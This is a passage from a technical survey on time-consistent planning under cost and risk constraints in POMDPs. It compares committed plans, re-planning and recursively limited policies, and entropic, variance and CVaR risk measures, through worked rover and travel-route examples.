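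When costs are never negative, the recursive limits reduce to the rule that W(h) must not exceed d on any history, though Ho and colleagues do not state it this way. If the running total always stays within d, so does its expected final value from any point. A running total above d breaks the limit immediately, because later costs cannot reduce it. The recursive limits are therefore a sample-path constraint on costs as the agent estimates them.

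Ho and colleagues describe their formulation as a balance between a limit on the average and a limit on the worst case. They consider a worst-case limit too conservative for problems with hidden states. This balance disappears when the agent can see the state, because its estimates then equal the actual costs. The recursive limits become the kind of constraint that Haviv recommended and have the same drawback, because no policy satisfies them in the discounted version of his example.

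Because recursive limits rule out damage that the agent can foresee, a designer who imposes them could raise the rover's permitted reward by removing its sensor. Without the sensor, the rover's belief would stay at 0.5 and the expected cost of tunnel A at 5, so the limits would let it take A and earn 12. With the sensor, it can earn at most 10. The committed plan takes A with or without the sensor, and half of the rovers hit rocks either way.

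### Searching for a permitted policy

Ho and colleagues also developed an algorithm for these problems, called ARCS (Admissibility Recursively Constrained Search). It first computes a policy that keeps expected cost as low as possible, to have something to fall back on, and then builds a tree of histories. Each node of the tree contains a belief, the remaining budget, upper and lower bounds on the achievable reward and cost, and a number of steps for which the current policy is certain to stay within its limits. The algorithm repeats three operations:

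1. It extends the tree along a sampled history, choosing the steps at random half the time and otherwise following the most promising actions.
2. It works backward along that history and updates the bounds, allowing only actions whose expected cost fits the remaining budget.
3. It removes nodes where even the lowest possible cost exceeds the budget, and actions that cannot be part of an optimal policy.

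ARCS stops when it has a policy that is certain never to exceed the limits and whose reward is within a chosen margin of the optimum. Ho and colleagues prove that any policy it returns when it stops has both properties, but they also say that it may never stop.

The difficulty lies at the ends of the branches, where the agent falls back on the low-cost policy. ARCS accepts such an end point if the low-cost policy will incur no further cost, or if the budget could cover that policy's highest one-step cost at every step forever. The second test can reject a policy that stays within budget. Suppose the discount factor is 0.95, the remaining budget is 2, and the low-cost policy costs 0.1 per step. Its total cost is 0.1/0.05 = 2, which equals the budget, and the budget remains at (2 − 0.1)/0.95 = 2 after every step. But if the same policy would cost 0.2 in some belief that the agent never reaches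 from here, the test requires a budget of 0.2/0.05 = 4. The test then fails at every depth, so searching deeper does not help. A user can still stop ARCS early and take the best policy found so far, along with the number of steps for which it is safe.

### Committed, re-planned and recursively limited policies

The main experiment used four kinds of problem. The first was the cave example, with a sensor accuracy of 0.85 instead of 0.8. In Constrained Tiger, the agent has to open one of two doors without meeting a tiger, and incurs a cost of 1 each time it listens for it. In Constrained RockSample, which Ho and colleagues ran in several sizes, a rover decides which rocks to examine. Tunnels is a larger version of the cave, with three tunnels that have rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0.5 and contain rocks with probability 0.8, 0.4 and 0. The agent's observations become more accurate as it gets closer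 to the rocks.

Ho and colleagues computed the committed plan with CGCP, an existing algorithm that finds nearly optimal policies for constrained POMDPs. Their re-planner ran CGCP again at every step with the updated belief and the carried-over budget. Each method had 300 seconds to plan, and the re-planner had that long for every action. They simulated each policy 1,000 times, except the re-planner, which they simulated only 100 times because it was slow. Each simulation lasted up to 20 steps.

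Each cell of the table gives the mean discounted reward, followed by the share of runs in which the carried-over budget became negative. Ho and colleagues call this share the violation rate.

| Problem (cost limit) | Committed plan | Re-planning | Recursive limits (ARCS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave (5) | 12.00; 0.51 | 6.12; 0 | 10.00; 0 |
| Tiger (3) | −1.69; 0.75 | −2.98; 0.14 | −5.75; 0 |
| Tiger (1.5) | −62.1; 0.67 | −72.4; 0.76 | −75.1; 0 |
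| RockSample(4,4) (1) | 10.43; 0.51 | 1.68; 0.78 | 6.52; 0 |
| RockSample(5,7) (1) | 11.98; 0.41 | 9.64; 0.18 | 11.77; 0 |
| RockSample(7,8) (1) | 10.78; 0.36 | 11.17; 0.20 | 6.61; 0 |
| Tunnels (1) | 1.61; 0.50 | 1.22; 0.31 | 1.03; 0 |

The cave results match the argument closely. The re-planner's mean reward of 6.12, its mean cost of 3.25 and their standard errors fit the following tally of the 100 runs. In 51 runs the report was good, and the rover took A and earned 12 each time, although it hit rocks in eight of them. In the other 49 the report was bad, and the rover turned away at a cost of 5 and earned nothing. Taking B at the start would also have cost 5, but it would have earned 10.

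In Tunnels, the committed plan entered the tunnel with the highest reward 51% of the time even after observing rocks there. The ARCS policy never entered it, and chose between the other two tunnels according to what it observed. The committed plan earned about 57% more reward than the ARCS policy.

### What counts as a violation

The original problem limits only the average cost from the start, and these violation rates are measured against a new limit that it never imposed. The committed plans met the original limit, apart from small deviations that sampling can explain. Their mean cost was 5.19 in the cave (limit 5, standard error 0.16), 3.00 in the first Tiger problem (limit 3), and 1.01 in Tunnels (limit 1). A plan can therefore do what its designer asked and still have a violation rate of 0.75. ARCS scores zero because it searches only among policies that cannot violate the new limit.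 The rates do support Ho and colleagues' claim that such behavior is common in constrained POMDPs.

Violation rates also don't distinguish large violations from small ones. In the cave, the expected cost after a bad report far exceeds the remaining budget. In RockSample(4,4), the committed plan exceeded the limit of 1 in 51% of runs, but its mean cost over all runs was 0.51. Even if the other runs had zero cost, the violating runs must have exceeded the limit by very little on average.

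Ho and colleagues write that re-planning lowers the violation rate, though not to zero, but their own figures show that the rate rose in two problems. In RockSample(4,4), it rose from 0.51 to 0.78, far more than sampling error could produce with 100 runs, and the reward fell from 10.43 to 1.68. The rise in the second Tiger problem, from 0.67 to 0.76, is less certain, at about twice its standard error.

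The paper mentions RockSample(7,8) as the one case in which re-planning did not reduce the reward. But the re-planner's mean of 11.17 has a standard error of 1.53, much larger than the difference from 10.78. The standard error of the re-planner's violation rate, 0.13, is what one would expect from about ten runs, not 100.

An agent with a carried-over budget can still overspend, for several reasons. One is that CGCP's policies may randomize. Suppose the agent has 1 left in its budget and can choose between an action that costs 1.5 and one that costs nothing. A plan that takes the costly action with probability 2/3 is permitted because its expected cost is exactly 1, but in two runs out of three the agent incurs the full 1.5 and its budget falls below zero. The agent can also reach a belief from which no permitted plan exists, as in state z of the discounted Haviv example, and a solver with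 a time limit can underestimate future costs. Ho and colleagues do not separate these causes, so the reason for the result in RockSample(4,4) remains open.

None of these experiments tests re-planning with a fresh budget. In the cave, the fresh and carried-over budgets are practically equal when the rover re-plans, so the result would be the same. In the other problems, an agent that reset its budget at every step could incur much higher costs than the re-planner in the table.

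The rewards under recursive limits also call for some caution, because they depend on the search as well as the limits. Ho and colleagues also ran the problems with a limit of 1,000, which restricts nothing. In RockSample(5,7), ARCS found a policy worth 14.9 in 300 seconds, while SARSOP, a standard algorithm for unconstrained POMDPs, found one worth 23.9. After 1,000 seconds, ARCS had reached only 15.3. So part of ARCS's low reward in the larger problems may come from an unfinished search.

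### Planners that must re-plan

CGCP can compute a whole policy in advance, so re-planning with it is optional. For larger problems, researchers often use Monte Carlo tree search, which plans only from the agent's current belief. It simulates many possible futures, concentrates on the promising ones, and selects one action. After the agent acts, the planner starts again from the new belief, so under a cost constraint it needs a rule for setting the next budget.

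Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*, introduced the method on which several later planners build, CC-POMCP. It raises or lowers a multiplier on cost during the search until the expected cost at the root of the tree meets the limit. In their explanation of the next budget, Lee and colleagues set it to the cost that the plan expects from the new belief, which is the allocated budget. The rule in their pseudocode is different. If the agent took action a with probability π(a), the new budget is

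[d − π(a) · c(a) − Σ π(a′) · Q(a′)] / (γ · π(a)),

where c(a) is the immediate cost of a, the sum runs over the actions a′ that the agent might have taken instead, and Q(a′) is the expected total cost after a′. In the example with a cost of 1.5 and a budget of 1, this leaves exactly zero after the costly action, and not −0.5. The rule thus sets aside budget for the actions the agent did not draw, but not for the observations it did not receive. When the action is not random, the rule reduces to (d − c)/γ. In the cave it would leave 5 after either report, and the rover would turn back after a bad one.

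Later work on partially observed problems mostly carries the remaining budget forward. In *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning*, Jamgochian, Buurmeijer and colleagues (2023) search over ready-made controllers, such as "find your position safely", instead of single actions. Their planner updates the budget to (d − c)/γ but never lets it fall below zero, so it ignores any overspending. They prove that if every controller keeps to the budget it receives, the planner stays within the original limit in expectation, however short the search. In a task where a robot must find its position before heading for a goal, their planner earned a reward of 68.6, compared with 5.9 and −9.2 for two planners without such controllers. All three stayed within the cost limit on average, so the gain probably comes from the controllers rather than the budget rule.

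In *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent*, Stocco, Chundi and colleagues (2024) apply the carried-over budget inside the search tree as well as between steps, giving each history in the tree its own budget and multiplier. A single multiplier is enough in principle if the only limit is at the root and the agent may randomize, but the multiplier can differ between histories when each has its own limit. Stocco and colleagues note that their method could also plan for the recursively constrained problems of Ho and colleagues.

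Their results show a similar trade-off. In a Tiger problem with a cost limit of 0.9, local multipliers reduced the share of runs that exceeded the limit from 59% to 27%, but the mean reward fell from −4.8 to −16.2. The mean cost was within the limit both with local multipliers (0.30) and without them (0.66). In the robot localization task, the share fell from 10% to 2% with little change in reward. In a carbon storage problem that allowed no cost, the share rose from eight runs in ten to nine in ten.

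A carried-over budget also appears in *Solving Stochastic Orienteering Problems with Chance Constraints Using Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2024), where a robot travels between locations at uncertain cost. After each trip, the algorithm subtracts the actual cost from the budget and plans again. The run fails if the budget runs out before the robot reaches its destination. *ConstrainedZero* (2024) replaces the cost budget with a limit on the probability of failure, which a neural network estimates. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) keeps the original constraint, with one limit counted from the initial state distribution.

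### When the next budget is the plan's own share

In *Threshold UCT*, Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024) consider CC-POMCP's update unsound. Their planner is for problems where the agent sees the state. At each node of the tree, it estimates which combinations of cost and reward are achievable. From these estimates it computes how much cost the plan allows after each possible outcome, so the next budget depends on which outcome occurs. If the plan leaves some of the budget unused, the planner spreads the surplus over the outcomes, in case its estimates of future cost are too low.

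Kurečka and colleagues require a budget update to meet two conditions. The cost of the action plus the discounted average of the new budgets must not exceed the old budget, and each new budget must be at least what the plan needs from the state reached. They show that CC-POMCP can violate the second condition, because its update ignores which outcome occurred, and that the agent may then exceed the original limit. The re-planner with a carried-over budget did the same in the discounted Haviv example.

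The experiments compared the planners on grid mazes with traps and on a model of Manhattan traffic, in which a vehicle accepts maintenance jobs and incurs a cost when it finishes late. Each of several thousand configurations was run 300 times. In Manhattan, Threshold UCT kept its mean cost within the limit in about 74% of configurations. CC-POMCP did so more often, but it refused almost all the jobs and in some cases earned only about a tenth as much as Threshold UCT. Another planner, RAMCP, often earned high rewards but frequently exceeded the limit. The paper attributes CC-POMCP's low rewards to both the budget update and a multiplier that adjusts too slowly, so the comparison does not measure the effect of the update alone.

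In the cave, the rule of Kurečka and colleagues would give the rover a budget of 8 after a bad report, and the rover would continue into tunnel A as originally planned. Ho and colleagues would call that self-destruction, because in their view the limit should apply again at every step. Kurečka and colleagues treat the original limit as the requirement, and a planner that departs from the plan's allocation may break it. Better search would not resolve this disagreement, because the two groups are solving different problems.

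*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) also limits the expected discounted cost from every history onward, but each state's limit is fixed regardless of past costs. In the paper's example, the agent starts in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability and then moves to s₃, where it can take an action that earns 1 and costs 1. The limit is 0 in s₁ and 1 in the other two states. A stationary policy behaves the same way in s₃ whether the agent came from s₁ or s₂, so to meet the limit in s₁ it must never take the action, and it earns nothing. A policy that remembers the starting state takes the action only after s₂ and earns γ/2.

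Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately optimal stationary policy is NP-hard, whereas an algorithm can approximate the best history-dependent policy in polynomial time if the policy it returns may exceed each limit by a small margin. The agent keeps a target for the reward and cost it should still achieve and updates it after every step, so it doesn't need to store the whole history.

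The target matters when an agent re-plans. An agent that reaches s₃ from s₁ and solves the problem again, with only the limit for s₃, will take the action. Its expected cost from s₁ is then γ instead of 0, which breaks the limit at s₁ even though each plan satisfied the limit it was solved under.

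## A travel plan with a limit on risk: why consistent risk measures are not enough

A limit on expected cost allows rare disasters, so designers sometimes limit a risk measure instead, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Research in finance has identified risk measures that are "time-consistent". A constraint built from such a measure does not in general produce a plan that re-planning would leave unchanged, because "time-consistent" refers to two different properties.

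### One name for two properties

De Lara and Leclère (2015), in *Building up time-consistency for risk measures and dynamic optimization*, distinguish time consistency of risk measures from time consistency of optimization problems. A dynamic risk measure assigns a value to a random future cost at each time, given what is then known. It is time-consistent if it meets the following condition for any two cost streams that are identical up to some date. If the first stream is at least as risky as the second from that date on, whatever has happened by then, it must also be at least as risky today. A sequence of optimization problems is time-consistent if the plan that is optimal at the start stays optimal in every later problem. A risk measure only compares given costs, whereas an optimization problem searches among plans and may also impose a constraint.

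The two properties are easy to confuse because both are often established by working backward one step at a time. De Lara and Leclère compare two ways to assess a stream of random costs. The first adds up the costs over time and then assesses the risk of the total. The second assesses the risk of the last cost, adds the cost before it, assesses the risk of the result, and so on back to the start. The second method is always time-consistent if a higher cost never lowers the assessment at any step. The first has the same guarantee when adding costs and assessing risk can be done in either order without changing the result, as they can when the risk measure is an expectation.

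### A trip with a limit on entropic risk

Osogami and Morimura describe a problem in which the objective and the constraint both use time-consistent measures, yet the plan does not last. A traveler wants to get from A to C quickly while avoiding a very long delay. The objective is to minimize the expected total travel time X, and the constraint limits the entropic risk of X to 130 minutes. Entropic risk is

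ERM(X) = (1/θ) · ln E[exp(θX)],

where θ is positive and determines how strongly long trips count. As θ approaches zero, entropic risk approaches the mean, and as θ grows, it approaches the longest possible trip. A trip whose length is certain has an entropic risk equal to that length. Here θ is 0.1, so each extra 10 minutes multiplies a trip's weight by about 2.7.

Traffic is normal with probability 0.8 and busy with probability 0.2. From A, the traveler can drive to B or B′. Either drive takes 10 minutes, and the traveler learns on arrival whether traffic is normal or busy. The road from B to C takes 50 minutes in normal traffic and 110 in busy traffic. The direct road from B′ to C takes 60 minutes in normal traffic. In busy traffic, it takes 70 minutes with probability 0.8 and 150 minutes with probability 0.2. A link road from B′ to B takes 5 minutes.

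The table lists the five possible plans. Its last two columns give the variance in squared minutes and the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which here is the average length of the worst 20% of trips.

| Plan | Minutes if normal | Minutes if busy | Mean | Entropic risk | Variance | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B–C | 60 | 120 | 72.0 | 104.0 | 576 | 120 |
| A–B′–C | 70 | 80 or 160 | 75.2 | 127.8 | 313 | 96 |
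| A–B′–B–C | 65 | 125 | 77.0 | 109.0 | 576 | 125 |
| To B′, then via B if normal, direct if busy | 65 | 80 or 160 | 71.2 | 127.8 | 359 | 96 |
| To B′, then direct if normal, via B if busy | 70 | 125 | 81.0 | 109.1 | 484 | 125 |

All five plans satisfy the limit of 130. The fourth has the lowest mean, so the traveler sets off for B′, intending to go via B in normal traffic and directly to C in busy traffic.

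At B′ the traveler solves the problem again. In normal traffic, the detour via B still takes 65 minutes in total and is still the better choice. In busy traffic, the direct road takes 80 or 160 minutes in total, with an entropic risk of 143.9. This exceeds the limit, so the traveler has to take the detour, which takes 125 minutes in total with certainty. A traveler who re-plans therefore always drives A–B′–B–C, which takes 5 minutes longer than A–B–C in both normal and busy traffic, so A–B–C is always better.

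A traveler who commits to the first plan averages 71.2 minutes. One who foresees the change of mind at B′ drives to B instead and averages 72 minutes. The naive re-planner averages 77 minutes. Like the rover in the cave, the re-planner makes its first move as part of a plan that it later abandons.

Resetting the budget at B′ instead of carrying it over would make no difference here. Osogami and Morimura count the 10 minutes already driven, which leaves a limit of 120 for the rest of the trip. The direct road in busy traffic has an entropic risk of 133.9 from B′, which exceeds both that limit and a fresh limit of 130.

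An allocated budget would preserve the plan. The following calculation is not in the paper. If L is the limit on total travel time in busy traffic, and a normal trip takes 65 minutes, the original constraint requires

0.8 · exp(0.1 × 65) + 0.2 · exp(0.1 × L) ≤ exp(0.1 × 130),

which allows L to be as high as 146. The direct road's 143.9 fits. In general, a branch with probability p can have an entropic risk of at most (1/θ) · ln(1/p) above the original limit. With θ = 0.1, this is 16 minutes for p = 0.2 and 46 minutes for p = 0.01. In the lottery example, where the limit was on an average, the winner's allowance grew in proportion to 1/ε. An entropic limit restrains what a plan may do in unlikely states far more tightly.

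The travel example has no discounting. With a discount factor γ, the entropic risk of γX at sensitivity θ equals γ times the entropic risk of X at the lower sensitivity θγ. An agent with θ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 therefore plans at the start as if its sensitivity will be 0.09 one step later and about 0.01 after 22 steps. If it re-plans with θ = 0.1 at each step, it is more cautious than it planned to be, and it may depart from the plan even without a constraint. In De Lara and Leclère's terms, entropic risk can be exchanged with addition but not with discounting.

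### Two conditions for a plan to last

Osogami and Morimura prove that a problem is time-consistent in every model if it meets two conditions. First, the objective must be "optimality-consistent", which means that if plan Z is certain to be at least as good as plan Y tomorrow, and has some chance of being strictly better, then Z must be strictly better today. Second, as mentioned earlier, any plan that satisfies the constraint today must be certain to satisfy it tomorrow.

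Expectation and entropic risk are both optimality-consistent. The problem in the travel example comes from the second condition. The plan's entropic risk rises from 127.8 at A to 143.9 at B′ in busy traffic, so a plan that was within the limit of 130 at A exceeds it at B′.

Time-consistency of a risk measure differs slightly from optimality-consistency. In the comparison above, it requires only that Z be at least as good as Y today, so it permits ties. Osogami and Morimura (2015), in *When the optimal policy is independent of the initial state*, illustrate this with an agent that minimizes its worst possible cost. With probability 0.5 it faces an unavoidable cost of 4. Otherwise it can choose between a cost of 2 and a cost of 1. The worst case is 4 whichever it chooses, so a plan that picks the cost of 2 is optimal at the start, even though the cost of 1 is clearly better once the agent has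 to choose.

Each condition is necessary only to guarantee time consistency in every problem. For any constraint that violates the second condition, Osogami and Morimura construct a problem in which all permitted plans are equally good and one of them later becomes forbidden. For any objective that is not optimality-consistent, they construct an unconstrained problem in which an optimal plan later becomes inferior. A particular problem can still be time-consistent when a condition fails. For example, if the traveler's limit were 150 instead of 130, the direct road would be permitted in busy traffic and the traveler would keep the first plan.

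An expected-cost budget also fails the second condition, even though expectation is a time-consistent risk measure. In the discounted version of Haviv's example, the expected cost is exactly 1 at x and 2 at z. A constraint checks whether a measure's value is within a limit, and the result of that check can be inconsistent over time even when the measure is consistent.

The same is true of limits on the probability of overspending and on the probability of missing a goal. But a limit on the largest possible total cost satisfies the second condition, because new information can rule out the worst outcome but cannot make it worse. Rules about when an action is available also cause no problem, since a designer can write them into the model's states and transitions.

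However, the two conditions are not quite sufficient. The proof in the 2015 report uses the switching argument for Bellman's principle, but it does not show that the improved plan was permitted in the previous state. Suppose the largest possible cost must be at most 1 today and at most 5 tomorrow. Every plan that meets today's limit will also meet tomorrow's, as the theorem requires. But tomorrow the agent may switch to a more rewarding plan that costs 3, which today's limit forbids.

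The missing condition is the converse, that a plan which satisfies the constraint in every state it may reach next must also satisfy it now. A fixed limit on the largest possible total cost also meets this condition. Osogami and Morimura also give a necessary and sufficient condition that avoids the gap by combining the constraint and the objective into one score. Every forbidden plan scores zero, and every permitted plan gets a positive score that rises with the objective. The condition is that this combined score must be optimality-consistent.

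As a remedy, they propose imposing the limit in every state the plan may reach, much like the recursive limits in the rover experiments. If entropic risk must be at most 130 at B′ as well as at A, the traveler can no longer plan to take the direct road in busy traffic. The best remaining plan is A–B–C, which takes only 0.8 minutes longer on average than the original plan. The missing condition holds here, because if the entropic risk is within 130 in every next state, it is also within 130 now.

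### Variance and CVaR

Some popular risk measures, such as variance, do not rank outcomes consistently even outside a constraint. Osogami and Morimura's 2015 report uses the same roads but replaces the entropic limit with a limit of 360 on the variance. The fourth plan, with a variance of 359, is again the best one permitted. In busy traffic, the direct road from B′ has a variance of 1,024 (the report prints 1,124), while the detour has none, because its length is then certain. The re-planner again drives A–B′–B–C.

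This time the re-planner also breaks its original limit. Measured from A, its route has a variance of 576, because trips in busy traffic take an hour longer than trips in normal traffic. At B′ the traveler already knows which kind of trip it is on, so the variance calculated there excludes that difference. Under the entropic limit, the re-planned route was wasteful but had a risk of only 109.

Imposing the variance limit in every state does not help, because it rules out all five plans. Only two have a variance below 360 from A, and both are ruled out because they use the direct road in busy traffic. Osogami and Morimura write that imposing the limit in every state resolves the inconsistency because it rules out the original plan at A. But the problem becomes consistent only because no plan is left, as in Haviv's example under a sample-path constraint.

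Even when permitted plans exist, the strengthened limit can still fail because variance does not satisfy the condition described above. Suppose an agent must pay 10 if a fair coin lands tails and can choose to pay 9 or 5 if it lands heads, with a variance limit of 1 in every state. Before the toss, planning to pay 9 after heads gives a variance of 0.25, while planning to pay 5 gives 6.25. The agent therefore plans to pay 9, solely to bring the two outcomes closer together. Once the coin has landed heads, either payment has zero variance and satisfies the limit, so the agent pays 5.

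Minimizing CVaR can lead to inconsistent plans even without a constraint. Suppose the traveler minimizes the CVaR of travel time over the worst 20% of trips. From A, the second and fourth plans tie at 96 minutes, and both begin by driving to B′. If traffic is busy, the traveler then considers the worst 20% of the trips that are still possible. In those trips the direct road takes 150 minutes and the detour takes 115, so the traveler switches to the detour. The traveler also takes the detour in normal traffic. The re-planned route has a CVaR of 125 minutes from A, which is worse than both the planned 96 and the 120 of A–B–C.

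From A, the worst 20% of trips are all the trips in busy traffic, which average 96 minutes, though many take only 80. Once the traveler reaches B′ in busy traffic, the worst 20% includes only the very long trips, which make up 4% of all trips from A. A traveler who still plans by "the worst 20%" at B′ is therefore considering a smaller and more extreme part of the original risk.

A CVaR limit combines this shift with the usual weakness of constraints. The following calculations are not in the report. A traveler who minimizes expected time with a CVaR limit of 130 starts with the fourth plan and switches to the detour in busy traffic, as under the entropic limit. With a limit of 100, the fourth plan is still permitted at A, but in busy traffic the direct road has a CVaR of 160 and the detour 125, so the traveler has no permitted way to reach C.

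### Losing money on reversals

Others may be able to exploit an agent whose preferences reverse predictably. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, by Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, adapts an example from earlier work in which a reversal is certain. Someone tosses the same coin twice. The probability of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, and the agent evaluates any cost using whichever probability gives the higher expected cost. A bet costs the agent 100 if the tosses differ and nothing if they match.

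Before the first toss, the probability that the tosses differ is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 in either case, so the agent values the bet at a cost of 48. After the first toss, whichever way the coin has landed, the less favorable of the two possible probabilities that the second toss will differ is 0.6, so the agent values the bet at a cost of 60. The agent therefore prefers the bet to a certain cost of 50 before the first toss but reverses that preference afterward.

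A dealer could profit from this. In this example, the agent owes 50. The dealer charges 1 to take over the debt and give the agent the bet instead, and the agent accepts because 49 is less than 50. After the first toss, the dealer offers to reverse the exchange for 9, and the agent accepts because 59 is less than 60. The agent owes 50 again and has paid the dealer 10. The dealer took no risk because the exchange was reversed before the second toss.

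Osogami and Morimura make this argument with a story from Ainslie about a person who discounts the future at a non-constant rate. Every spring she sells her winter coat cheaply, because next winter seems far off, and every autumn she buys it back at a high price. They conclude that a time-consistent trader could take unlimited money from such a person, and that similar arguments apply under uncertainty.

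The total is unlimited only if the trades can go on forever and the victim never learns. The argument also depends on naive re-planning. An agent committed to the bet would refuse the second exchange, and one that foresaw its own reversal would refuse the first. So an agent should not combine an inconsistent criterion with naive re-planning. Even with no one trading against it, the traveler wastes 5 minutes on every trip.

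### Risk measures built one step at a time

An iterated risk measure avoids reversals by construction. To compute it, one applies a one-step risk measure to the final cost, given the information available just before, then applies a one-step measure to the result from one step earlier, and so on back to the present. Ruszczyński (2010) developed dynamic programming for MDPs with such an objective. Expectation and entropic risk are special cases, because applying them step by step gives the same number as applying them once to the total cost.

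With a one-step CVaR over the worst 20%, the direct road in busy traffic has a value of 160 at B′. From A, the worst 20% consists of the busy case, so the original plan also has a value of 160, whereas ordinary CVaR gives it 96. Always taking the detour has a value of 125, and A–B–C has the lowest value, 120. The traveler therefore drives to B and has no reason to regret it.

Iterated CVaR still allows ties between plans. If the road from A to B were closed, the traveler could always take the detour, or could take the direct road in normal traffic and the detour in busy traffic. Both plans have a value of 125 because only busy traffic affects the value, but the second wastes 5 minutes in normal traffic. *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs* (Shapiro and Pichler, 2016) shows that when there are ties like this, some optimal plans remain optimal at later steps and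 others do not. A plan computed backward, with the best choice in every state, does remain optimal. Giving the mean a positive weight at every step removes the problem, since a better outcome in any branch then improves the total.

Iterated risk measures make the objective consistent, but they don't do the same for a limit on risk. The traveler's first plan failed under an entropic limit even though entropic risk is an iterated measure. To make the constraint consistent too, the designer has to impose the limit in every later state or allocate the limit among those states.

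They are also harder to explain. A manager can understand "the average of the worst 20% of trips" more directly than the average of the worst 20% of averages of the worst 20%. For costs that arrive over time, Shapiro and Pichler interpret the nested value as the total of insurance premiums when one buys cover at each stage for the next period only. A designer might prefer a measure that is simple to state and also consistent when the agent applies it afresh at each step. Shapiro and Pichler report that, under certain regularity conditions, the only candidates among convex measures that depend solely on the probabilities of the outcomes are entropic risk and its two extremes, expectation and the worst case, which rules out CVaR.

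### How conservative iteration is

Managers told Iancu and colleagues that iterated measures seem "overly conservative", because they compound caution over time. The traveler's example fits that impression, since the iterated measure gives 160 instead of 96, but iterated measures aren't always more conservative.

Their counterexample has 16 equally likely outcomes in four groups of four. The agent learns the group first and the outcome second, and it measures risk by CVaR, here the average cost of the worst 75% of outcomes. This version simplifies their costs to 1 and 0. Suppose every outcome costs 1 in two of the groups, and half the outcomes cost 1 in the other two. Twelve of the 16 outcomes then cost 1, so ordinary CVaR is 1. Iterated CVaR gives 1 for each of the first two groups and 2/3 for each of the others, then averages the worst three groups to get 8/9, which is lower than ordinary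 CVaR.

Now suppose that three groups each have three outcomes that cost 1 and one that costs 0, and that every outcome in the fourth group costs 0. Only nine outcomes cost 1, so the worst twelve average 0.75. But the worst three outcomes in each of the first three groups all cost 1, so iterated CVaR is 1. Iterating CVaR can therefore lower the assessment as well as raise it.

Suppose ordinary CVaR uses the worst fraction ε of outcomes, and a two-step iterated CVaR uses the fractions ε₁ and ε₂. Iancu and colleagues show that the iterated version never exceeds the ordinary one, whatever the probabilities in the model, if and only if ε₁ · ε₂ ≥ ε. For example, iterated CVaR over the worst 20% of the worst 20% never gives a higher figure than ordinary CVaR over the worst 4%.

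To guarantee instead that the consistent measure never understates the ordinary one, a designer has to make it much stricter. When all branches are equally likely and ε is as small as it usually is in finance, the first step can use ε, but the second has to use the worst possible outcome. With more steps, the tightest such measure becomes more conservative over time. It evaluates any state whose probability is at most 1 − ε by its worst case. In the travel example, with ε = 0.2, this applies to both normal and busy traffic, so from B′ onward the traveler would consider only the longest possible trip.

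The coin example shows the general effect of this tightest upper bound. Under the ordinary measure, the probability of heads is either 0.4 for both tosses or 0.6 for both. Under the consistent version, the probability can differ from toss to toss, and can even depend on how the first toss landed. The bet then has a cost of 60 both before and after the first toss, so the agent refuses it from the start and never reverses its preference. It does this to guard against a coin whose bias changes between tosses, which is unnecessary if the designer knows that the bias is fixed.

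Iancu and colleagues also study how close a consistent measure can come to a given inconsistent one. For CVaR with two steps and equally likely branches, the best consistent lower bound is always proportionally closer to the original measure than the best consistent upper bound. For broader classes of risk measures, computing the gap is NP-hard. A designer therefore usually has to choose between a consistent measure that stays close to the original and one that never understates it.

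### Scenarios that can no longer happen

Consistent criteria have a justification beyond convenience. Shapiro's *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming* proposes that an optimal decision should not depend on scenarios the decision-maker already knows cannot happen. Ordinary expected cost satisfies this principle, as do nested (also called iterated) measures. Minimizing the mean plus a penalty for absolute deviation from the mean violates it when there are more than two stages, because the mean is an average over all branches, including those that can no longer happen.

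CVaR violates the principle in an instructive way. The CVaR of X over the worst fraction ε is the minimum, over all numbers r, of

r + (1/ε) · E[max(X − r, 0)].

Once r is fixed, the remaining objective is an ordinary expected cost, the average amount by which X exceeds r. Dynamic programming can minimize this cost, and the resulting plan stays optimal as long as r does not change. In the travel example, r = 70 is a correct choice at A. In busy traffic, the direct road exceeds 70 minutes by 26 on average and the detour by 55, so a traveler who remembers r = 70 takes the direct road as planned. Shapiro still classifies this formulation as inconsistent. The agent chose r at the start based on all scenarios, so trips in normal traffic influence what it does in busy traffic.

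He presents the principle as a further consideration when choosing a criterion, and adds that a policy that violates it can still be carried out, so a planner could commit to such a policy. Shapiro and Pichler observe that any problem can be made time-consistent by adjusting the later criteria to suit the original plan. For CVaR, they multiply the tail fraction, as information arrives, by the extra weight that the original CVaR gave to the branch that occurred.

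In the travel example, the original CVaR puts all its weight on busy traffic, which has a probability of 0.2, so the extra weight is 5. This raises the fraction of worst outcomes that CVaR averages from 20% to 100%, so the traveler in busy traffic should minimize the plain mean. The direct road has a mean total of 96 and the detour 125, so the traveler takes the direct road as planned. In normal traffic the extra weight is zero, and the traveler should consider only the worst case. Shapiro and Pichler describe the decision-maker as accepting more risk after encouraging results and less after discouraging ones. In this example, the rule does the reverse, because the original CVaR already accounts for the bad news by giving busy traffic all the weight.

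They call the result "seemingly" time-consistent because the later criteria depend on the plan they are supposed to justify. Over 1,000 trips, the committed traveler would expect 800 of 65 minutes, 160 of 80 and 40 of 160. The mean is 71.2 minutes, compared with 72 for always driving A–B–C, and the worst 20% of trips average 96 minutes instead of 120. The drawback is that 4% of trips take 160 minutes, whereas no trip on A–B–C takes more than 120.

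As with a limit on a whole fleet of machines, the committed plan suits a delivery company that answers for all its trips together. A single traveler who would miss a flight after 130 minutes has reason to follow Shapiro's principle, but should then apply the limit in every state from the beginning and drive to B. At every step, the re-planner also ignores scenarios that can no longer happen, yet it takes a route that is certain to be slower. It applies the principle only after choosing its first road by a criterion that violates the principle.

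## Agents that keep the remaining budget in the state

The traveler, the rover and the lottery player change course because they re-plan from a state that omits information used in the original plan. Under a limit on average cost, that information is the share of the budget allocated to the agent's current branch. Under a sample-path constraint, which Haviv recommended, the agent only needs to know how much of its budget is left.

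### A limit on every run as an ordinary MDP

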